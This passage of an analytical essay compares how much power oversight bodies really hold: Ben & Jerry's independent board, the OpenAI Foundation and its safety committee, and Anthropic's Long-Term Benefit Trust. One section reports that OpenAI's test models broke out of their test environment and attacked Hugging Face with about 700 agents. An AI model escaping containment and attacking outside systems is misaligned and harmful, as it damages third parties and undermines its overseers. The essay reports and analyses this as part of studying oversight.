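The dispute over Mittal continued separately in March 2026, when she sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it had tried to intimidate her into leaving. Magnum has accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

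Customers have mostly not sided with the board in what they buy. Ben & Jerry's sales grew by 9% over the first nine months of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). Jochanan Senf, the chief executive since 2025, told Brady, "The management team is running the business." Senf still comments publicly on democracy and elections, but Cohen complains that the company may no longer take positions that require some sacrifice. The foundation expects to suspend its work at the end of December.

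### Overseers who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue from this history that overseers may also do too much, while other scholars expect them to do too little. Investors cannot replace overseers, and nobody can design a bonus for success at a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Overseers may therefore both hurt investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their two examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman.

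They expect few companies to choose such overseers again unless investors can remove them. Their model is Anthropic's supermajority override, though they accept that it makes overseers more likely to do too little. They also doubt that overseers at one or two labs would protect the public much, since other labs would rush to take on any profitable projects those labs gave up.

Investors have good reason to worry, because a subsidiary's board with no money at stake made a decision that brought its parent lawsuits, investigations and a conflict with several states. But Fried and Reiter emphasize the financial damage more than the evidence justifies. They list billions in lost market value among the costs of the battle, even though they also mention Unilever's poor results. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

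The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted is stronger, because Zinger went from a licence that could run out to permanent ownership. But he did not receive the English-language trademarks, and the directors won promises worth $25 million for causes they cared about, though they say Unilever has not paid all of it.

The second half of "double trouble", the directors' failure to get what they wanted, happened only because Unilever overrode the board. If Unilever had let the licence lapse, investors might have lost money, but the directors would have got what they wanted, and Fried and Reiter say that such an arrangement could be said to have worked as intended. The worst result came from a board that could make a costly announcement but could not carry it out. One remedy is to give investors a way to remove the overseers, and another is to give the overseers the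 means to carry out their decisions.

### Was the agreement broken or badly made?

The board's defenders can argue that nothing was wrong with the design, and that an owner breaking the agreement doesn't show otherwise. On their account, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, broke the promise, settled, and broke it again, and Magnum then removed the directors who complained. Some of this is still allegation. The clause on removing directors is fairly plain, but the court has not yet decided whether the new term limits breach it.

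Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the legality is unsettled. They add that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if nobody could hold the directors to account. This may be the best evidence here that expectations matter. The removal clause was the same in 2021 as in December 2025, yet Unilever left the directors in place even as it lost patience and money. Once Magnum tried changing the bylaws, they were gone in about six weeks. Apparently, part of their security had been a belief that the owner would not try to remove them.

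But the owner had also changed. Fried and Reiter suggest that Magnum could deal with the directors more freely because it was less prominent than Unilever. By then the board could also no longer use the threat of publicity as leverage, and Magnum was about to inherit the lawsuit anyway. Because the stakes and the expectations both changed, the case can't be used to separate their effects cleanly.

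The defenders' reply also has a weakness, because whoever writes an agreement for a powerful owner has to assume that the owner may want to break it, and so has to plan for enforcement. The directors argue in their filing that, under Unilever's reading, their rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. That was a good reason to read the agreement their way, but it was also a risk that the sellers could have removed in 2000. They could have stated plainly that the directors may sue in the company's name, put the trademarks in a separate trust so that no buyer in Israel or anywhere else could get them without the trust's signature, and had Unilever pay the foundation's money in advance. The board would then have needed much less cooperation from a chief executive whom Unilever could dismiss, though Unilever might also have offered a good deal less than $326 million.

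## The OpenAI Foundation since 2025: control promised to public officials

OpenAI's nonprofit promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that it would stay in control of the business, so those two officials can step in to enforce the promise. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had to enforce their agreement with the company's owner themselves.

The promises came out of a dispute over whether the nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI. Investors reportedly disliked that control after the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, said the company's directors would then at best have balanced the charitable mission against shareholders' interests. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings,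 began a review in October 2024. OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the resulting structure, which took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The foundation started with a 26% stake in the Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

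### Powers on paper

The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on its 26% stake. As long as the foundation holds these shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the foundation. The word "sole" applies only to appointing directors, so the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else can remove them.

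The Group needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of act. It needs approval to change its governance guidelines or its stated mission, to merge or sell major assets, and to issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors (except some shares it uses in acquisitions) and to amend its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the foundation for harm.

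The foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the power that matters most for safety. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the foundation and the Group is supposed to give the foundation an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security decisions. OpenAI has to send California a copy of the contract but has not published it.

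The Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The foundation is a stockholder, so the rule should also exclude any concern for its grant money. The foundation had $167 billion by December 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If delaying a model cut that by a tenth, the foundation would lose nearly $17 billion. In March it had planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to a later report by Not For Private Gain (2026).

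| Power | Who can use it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the Group's directors | a majority of the foundation's board | directors who accept that they have lost their seats, or a court |
| Refusing approval for the six acts | the foundation's board | buyers and lenders who insist on seeing the approval |
| Halting a release | the safety committee | managers and engineers who hold the model back |
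| Counting only the mission | the Group's directors | someone willing to sue if they don't |
| Undertakings to California | its attorney general | a San Francisco court |
| Undertakings to Delaware | its attorney general | presumably a Delaware court |

The right to refuse approval is the most secure of these, because the foundation can exercise it by doing nothing. A company buying OpenAI for hundreds of billions of dollars would want the foundation's signature first, whatever OpenAI's executives had said about the foundation in interviews. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Group had done any of the six things without approval, and no refusal has become public either.

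The rule about motives is much harder to enforce. A director who releases a risky model for the money can argue that the release benefits humanity, and a judge cannot see what she was thinking. Most shareholders would earn less if they won a suit over a breach. The foundation could sue as a shareholder, but most of its directors would then be suing themselves.

### Directors who oversee themselves

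The foundation began with eight directors. Seven of them, including Altman, also made up the Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI said it shared directors between the two boards to "avoid fragmented governance".

Suppose the Group's board decides on Monday to release a model, and the foundation's board meets on Tuesday to consider overruling it. Seven of the foundation's eight directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be reviewing a decision they took part in, probably with no new information. If replacing the Group's board required a simple majority, five directors would have to agree, and at least four of them would be replacing a board they sit on.

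New members haven't changed that number. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They sit on both boards, and their companies buy OpenAI's products. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. If nobody has left, the foundation now has eleven directors and needs six for a majority. Even if Christiano and Kolter both stay off the Group's board, four of the six would have to come from it, compared with three if the two bankers hadn't joined.

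The attorneys general had asked for slightly more separation within a year. Delaware wanted at least two directors, one of them Kolter, to stay off the Group's board. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions only the nonprofit board, so he probably satisfies Delaware's wording. California's memorandum is stricter. It calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which seems to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not.

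Other details make the separation look weak. The lawyer who signed California's memorandum for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, one of the companies the nonprofit was promising to control. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the shared directors each year to keep their two sets of duties separate.

The foundation could hire its own experts to check the Group's work. The Group has to supply the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, although the foundation had hired people to run its grants. If it has none, the reason can't be a lack of legal rights. The foundation's board could demand more help, but most of its members are also directors of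 the Group.

Although the overlap between the boards makes the foundation less likely to give an order, an order that a majority did want would meet less resistance at the top. At Ben & Jerry's, a hostile owner undid the overseers' announcement. If OpenAI's shared directors decided to hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive, no rival board could countermand them and, as Fried and Reiter note, investors could not remove them. Staff could still leave, as they threatened to in 2023. They also have more to lose from a fall in the Group's value, since the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits and gave everyone ordinary shares.

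### Would an attorney general act?

If the directors don't police themselves, it is up to Jennings, Bonta or their successors to do it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

Fried and Reiter quote the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote about OpenAI in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". An attorney general has no shares in OpenAI to profit from, but the office may lack the staff or the will to challenge a company of this size.

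The memorandum provides only limited help with staff. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review decisions that require 21 days' notice: a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in the foundation's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The list does not include disagreements about whether a model is safe. For everything else, the office has quarterly meetings with the Group's senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with a committee of the foundation's board. A dispute like that of November 2023, which lasted five days, could begin and end between meetings.

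California may also be less willing to enforce its control because it has its own reasons to keep OpenAI happy. The memorandum opens by crediting the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy, and OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep its headquarters there. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court over Hershey when local voters were angry and jobs were at risk. An attorney general who halted a popular AI model might instead make voters angry.

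In the officials' favour, they have already made OpenAI give up a plan that investors had apparently wanted. Jennings's review took more than a year, and her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. An attorney general also wouldn't need to understand a model to enforce a plain promise, for example if the committee ordered a halt and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI has agreed that a San Francisco court will settle disputes, and it can't end the memorandum without California's consent. Bonta's office may already have begun enforcement. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance site, mentions that the office was investigating OpenAI in July 2026 but doesn't give the subject of the investigation.

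This record is more reassuring about mergers than about safety. In 2025 OpenAI had to wait for something it wanted from the officials. Now it can act first, and the officials have to find out, prepare a case and sue. They could recover some influence by announcing that they would go to court to defend any halt the committee ordered. OpenAI's engineers would then have a public reason to expect a halt to hold, before anyone had to choose sides. Jennings came fairly close to this when she spoke of a continuing duty to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety", but she didn't promise to back the committee.

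### What OpenAI has told the public

In its formal statements, OpenAI asserts the foundation's power with little qualification. On the day of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Altman also described the foundation as in control, according to MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025). The strongest claim is on the company's page about its structure, which states that the foundation "can replace directors at any time".

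Taylor gave a different impression at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign of how OpenAI's leaders really see the foundation. He may only have meant that the foundation doesn't do research, which was what the lawyer had asked about. Still, he chairs a board with a committee that can stop a release, and he didn't mention that power when describing who keeps OpenAI's models safe. The OpenAI Foundation's home page also presents the foundation mainly through its grant programmes.

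This is milder than an executive telling people that an oversight body will never act. Outsiders have been blunter. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the attempt to dismiss Altman, though its outcome supports his view. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

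Employees have good reason to discount formal assertions that the foundation is in control, as well as the criticism. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that the foundation would keep control, so it would be odd, and legally risky, for the company to announce anything else. Altman also said in 2023 that the board could fire him, but that statement didn't help the board when it fired him later that year.

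Investors have mostly expressed their view through the Group's valuation. The foundation's first stake implied a value of $500 billion. By June 2026 this had risen to $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself*, an increase of 70% in under eight months. Investors either expect no serious clash with the foundation or expect the foundation to lose one.

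A sale of shares to the public may force OpenAI to describe the foundation's power more exactly. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The public cannot read the draft, but buyers can sue if the final version leaves out an important risk. OpenAI's lawyers will therefore have a reason not to understate the foundation's power, even if its bankers would prefer to. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, has asked the American securities regulator to insist on full disclosure, according to CFi.CN.

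### Two delays and a hacking incident

The clearest evidence that OpenAI obeys the safety committee comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He said its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

This counts in the committee's favour, although Kolter's examples may date from before the restructuring, since the committee is older than the foundation's new form. A delay is also an easy order to follow, because nobody loses a job, the engineers keep working, and the company can still release the model a few weeks later. Following such an order doesn't show what would happen if the committee stopped OpenAI's most important product for a year.

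Musk's lawsuit is a poor test of whether the undertakings are enforceable. He is not a party to California's memorandum, which does not change its parties' rights in other lawsuits. The trial is useful here mainly because directors testified under oath about how the foundation works.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

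It isn't public whether the committee knew any of this at the time. Its best-known power would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee would have had to use its wider authority over safety practices, and it could only do that if someone told it what was happening. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

The committee presumably also approved Astra, a model that OpenAI had judged to have critical hacking abilities and released in early September. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents. Employees could see that OpenAI had released the model, but not whether the committee had set any conditions.

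### Three dismissals and a letter to the overseers

At the start of October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has described a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

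*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the researchers' own accounts. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

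On 8 October the researchers published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The next day ABC News quoted the company and the researchers but nobody from the committee or the foundation. The committee may have acted in private.

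It is unclear whether the committee had to act. It oversees safety "processes and practices", which surely include how staff may share information with an outside evaluator, but might not include the dismissal of one employee. Whether the matter counts as a safety issue is important because the Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, but can also consider the company's interests on personnel matters. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety issue.

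Even if OpenAI had good grounds, keeping them secret hurts the committee, whose members work part-time and depend on employees and outside evaluators to learn what is happening. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide it is safer not to pass on bad news, and may be slower to side with the committee in a dispute. A short public reply from the committee, even one that supported the company, would have helped by showing the staff that somebody independent had looked at the evidence.

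The staff may still be more willing to back a safety order than they were in 2023. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition on controlling the speed of AI development. Signing it took less courage than defying Altman would, but an engineer deciding whether to respect a halt would know that hundreds of her colleagues had signed a petition about a similar concern.

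## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a power described differently to different audiences

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to choose and remove directors, so it cannot halt a model's release, as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can. If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and then hope that management obeyed the new board. The trust's control therefore depends heavily on what people at Anthropic expect to happen if the trustees try to stop a release. Since 2023, Anthropic and its lawyers have described the trust as an experiment, an independent body, a source of advice and a body that elects most of the board.

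### Five trustees and four board seats

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that investment documents from 2021 had already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The company then spent two years on the legal design and the search for members. It created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes how the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

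Under Delaware law this is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because humanity can't sue, someone else has to be able to enforce the trustees' duties. At Hershey, the state's attorney general could do so. At Anthropic, the company itself can, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. This is probably less alarming than it looks, because they can only make the trustees follow the trust's rules, and dismissing an executive need not break any. Still, the people most likely to oppose an order from the trustees are also the ones who could take them to court.

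Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five still serving in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced another trustee in January, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer listed as a trustee.

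The board also had an empty seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter as it stood in early October. The board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Nobody had replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May.

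Going by these dates, the directors chosen by the trust seem to have been a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks. Narasimhan's appointment in mid-April made them four of seven, and Kreps's departure left them with three of six. Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

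### The founders' new share

Until 2026 the founders had no special votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them some, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. When the sale closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced, for about $93.5 billion. The company now has five classes of common stock:

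| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires it | yes |
| T | the trust, which has the only share | elects and removes four of the seven directors | none |
| F | a company that the seven co-founders own, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | none |
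| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |

The founders' 50.1% of the general votes doesn't depend on their wealth. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Together they would then own about 2% of Anthropic but keep their voting majority. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute their votes either.

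Two rules limit the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they could also slow the trust down unless its right to remove directors between elections survives the change.

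The trust has four board seats and the founders have three, and neither can remove the other's directors. On paper, this gives the trust control of the board, but it has no control over shareholders' general votes on other matters.

### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 there were three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of them. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees, which is called the supermajority override. Anthropic planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained board seats.

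The size of the majority needed for an override is the most important number in the arrangement, and Anthropic did not give it in 2023. The cover of the November 2026 prospectus describes every class of share but does not mention an override, though it does qualify the trust's authority over its directors with the word "generally".

The charter that loops read in October contained no override. It did allow Class T shares to become ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The filing fits that guess fairly well. According to KSL, Anthropic provided for the Class T stock going away or passing to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission. It would have had less reason to do so if the stock could never leave the trust.

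The share sale seems to have changed who can use an override. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This gives a purpose to the new Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Between October and November, Anthropic moved their creation from the completion of the sale to just before it, so that they would exist as soon as the founders' share did.

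What the percentage is measured against may matter as much as the percentage itself. If an override needed 75% of the general votes, the founders, who start with 50.1%, would need about half of everyone else's votes. At 85%, they would need about 70% of them. All the other shareholders together could reach only 49.9%, so they couldn't meet either threshold without the founders. If the rule instead counted shares owned, the founders would have only about 10%, and outside investors could in principle reach 85% without them. An employee who knows only the percentage therefore can't tell who has to agree.

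If Mowshowitz is right, the override's purpose has also changed. The lawyers presented the 2023 version as protection for shareholders against trustees who might go too far. In the newer version, the people who can overrule the trustees include the executives whom the trustees may need to dismiss. The two versions may also both exist.

### What Anthropic has told different people

The statements below come from public announcements, an article for corporate lawyers and investors, and the prospectus. American law requires a company's chief executive to sign such a filing, so Dario Amodei is also responsible for its wording. Anthropic included a group of governance risks in the prospectus's risk factors, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises what the filing denies the trustees. When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic published a statement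 from Shah alongside its own.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic, to the public | the trust "will elect a majority of the board within 4 years" | asserts power |
| 2023 | the same announcement | "We do not expect the LTBT to intervene" in daily decisions or ordinary strategy | predicts restraint |
| 2023 | the same announcement | "The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an experiment" | predicts restraint, loosely |
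| 2023 | the same announcement | "failsafe" provisions allow changes without the trustees' consent | states a legal limit |
| October 2023 | Morley and colleagues, to lawyers and investors | "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" | states a legal limit |
| October 2023 | the same article | "a kind of modest experiment" | predicts restraint, loosely |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, to the public | "an independent body designed to help Anthropic" | asserts independence, a mild claim of power |
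| June 2026 | Shah, the trust's chair, to the public | institutions around AI "will matter as much as the technology itself" | asserts power, in general terms |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, to the public | "has the authority to appoint members to Anthropic's board" | asserts power |
| June 2026 | the same announcement | trustees "advise the board and Anthropic's leadership on critical decisions" | predicts restraint |
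| October 2026 | Anthropic, to share buyers, as Popular AI summarises it | trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy | states a legal limit |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, to share buyers, as Lichtenberg quotes it | Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes | asserts the power of the founders and the trust |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, to share buyers, as KSL quotes it | plans for losing Class T "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" | states a legal limit |
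| November 2026 | Anthropic, to share buyers | the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" most directors | asserts power |

"Experiment" is the hardest of these to classify. It makes the trust sound small and temporary without stating a legal limit or a definite prediction. Anthropic had an honest reason to use the word, since nobody had tried this design before and the company might have needed to correct it. Still, an engineer who heard it in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the trust might not survive its first serious dispute.

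"Failsafe" is more accurate, because the override exists. But the word implies a particular danger, and the lawyers used it for a way to stop the trust. Many people would think of the trust itself as the failsafe, meant to stop the company if it becomes reckless.

The firmest statements of the trust's power are in the prospectus, even though investors have the most to fear from a strong trust. Share buyers could sue if they were misled, so Anthropic had good reason to state clearly that outsiders would not control the board. It faced no such threat when it announced new trustees. Those announcements mention the power to appoint directors but not the power to remove them, which is the power that would matter in a crisis.

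The 2023 announcement put the promised majority and the override on the same page, where investors and staff could read both, so these differences don't show that Anthropic deliberately told each audience what it wanted to hear. Anthropic's internal messages to staff, which are not public, could matter more than these public descriptions. If managers regularly tell new employees that the trust's directors can dismiss anyone, the word "experiment" from 2023 may have little influence on staff.

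### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism came before the trust had most of the board seats. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. If shareholders will accept only orders they approve of, the trust adds little to the votes they already have.

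Two years later, Loops found that the charter refers to a voting agreement, also secret, to which the trust seems to be a party. The agreement might contain only routine terms, or it might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, worries more about the trustees themselves. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that choosing five individuals for such a role was "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and that the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could raise doubts about their independence.

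Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its choices of director support this view, since Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell have run large organisations or worked in government, and none is known for research on AI risk. They would probably notice accounting fraud more readily than a dangerous result in a safety test.

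Still, calling the trust "powerless" goes too far. It has put several people on the board of a company worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price and, as far as the public documents show, can remove them without anyone's consent. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. That requirement is a real obstacle to overriding the trust, especially in the first days of a dispute, when someone must call a vote, explain it and count the result. The delay matters because a dispute can be decided quickly, as OpenAI's was in five days.

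Defenders can also argue, correctly, that a backstop need not act often. If managers drop a reckless plan because they know the directors would reject it, the trust has worked, and nobody outside will hear of it. But as with the limits on Weingast's ruler, an unused power that deters managers looks the same from outside as one that nobody would respect, so three years without a visible intervention are almost no evidence of which kind the trust has.

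Critics who call the trust powerless can weaken it. An employee who reads that claim, and assumes that her colleagues have read it too, has less reason to back the trust's orders. Stein-Perlman's title at least begins with "maybe", and Anthropic could have answered the criticism by publishing the agreement. Repeating the claim in 2026 would harm the trust and also mislead readers, because the trust has since gained the right to elect most of the directors.

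### If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei had hidden a serious danger from the board and should go, they could not dismiss him themselves. The directors could, but they owe their duties to the company and might disagree with the trustees who chose them. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them. With only four trustees in office, however, that vote could tie two to two.

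The board that loops described had three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. A tied vote would not dismiss anybody. The chief executive can normally break a tie, but loops notes an exception when he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would here. If he also had to stay out of the main vote, the trust's directors would win by three to two. The trustees could secure a majority by filling the empty seat first, but that would take time, and appointing a fourth director during a dispute would reveal their plan.

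Surprise would be difficult in any case, because the trustees must consult the company on certain key matters, and its president runs the board's meetings and sits on the committee for nominations and governance. Market Basket's directors avoided a similar problem by forming a committee without their chief executive. Anthropic's directors could perhaps do the same if they had the votes.

Dario Amodei would keep his board seat even if he lost his job as chief executive. His seat is not one the trust fills, and the founders' votes could keep him in it. His successor would then report to a board that included him. Sam Altman had no such protection at OpenAI in November 2023, when he lost his board seat and his job on the same day.

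The other founders would matter most at this point. If four of the seven sided with Amodei, they would control the Class F votes and could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. If they split with no majority, those votes would follow the public shareholders. The founders would also have a reason not to quit. If leaving Anthropic meant leaving the company that holds their share, a walkout by five of them would end their voting control after 90 days. OpenAI's staff had nothing comparable to lose by moving to Microsoft.

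An employee's choice still depends on whether she expects the order to hold, and her break-even belief is again c/(b + c + d). An engineer who joined for the mission might gain 2 (b) from backing an order that holds, lose 4 (c) from backing one that fails, and lose 2 (d) from opposing one that holds. She would back the order if she thought it had more than an even chance of holding. A colleague who cares more about the share price, and expects the dismissal to lower it, might have the same c and d but a b of −1. He would need to be 80% sure. If a rival lab then offered both of them the same pay, d would fall to zero. She would need to be 67% sure, and he wouldn't back the order however sure he was. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why early job offers could do as much damage at Anthropic as Microsoft's did at OpenAI.

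She also has to estimate the chance itself. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the staff will stay and an 80% chance that an override will fail. Multiplying the two gives 64%, but that is too low if the override needs the employees' votes, because the same colleagues would decide both questions. If they are willing to work under the new chief executive, they will probably not vote to restore the old one, so her estimate could be close to 80%.

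The employees' votes could help the trust. At OpenAI, staff who doubted the campaign for Altman had to sign the letter or leave their names off it. A vote on an override would let doubters learn how many they were, particularly if managers couldn't see how each person voted. An open vote, however, could create the same pressure as the letter. Calling a vote would also be risky for the founders, because a defeat would show the whole company that most employees accepted the dismissal.

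The public listing adds another signal, because everyone at Anthropic can now see the share price fall or recover within minutes of an announcement. A 20% drop on the first morning might only reflect how much investors value Amodei, but employees could read it as a forecast that he will return. In Angeletos and Werning's model, a visible signal of this kind makes several outcomes possible again.

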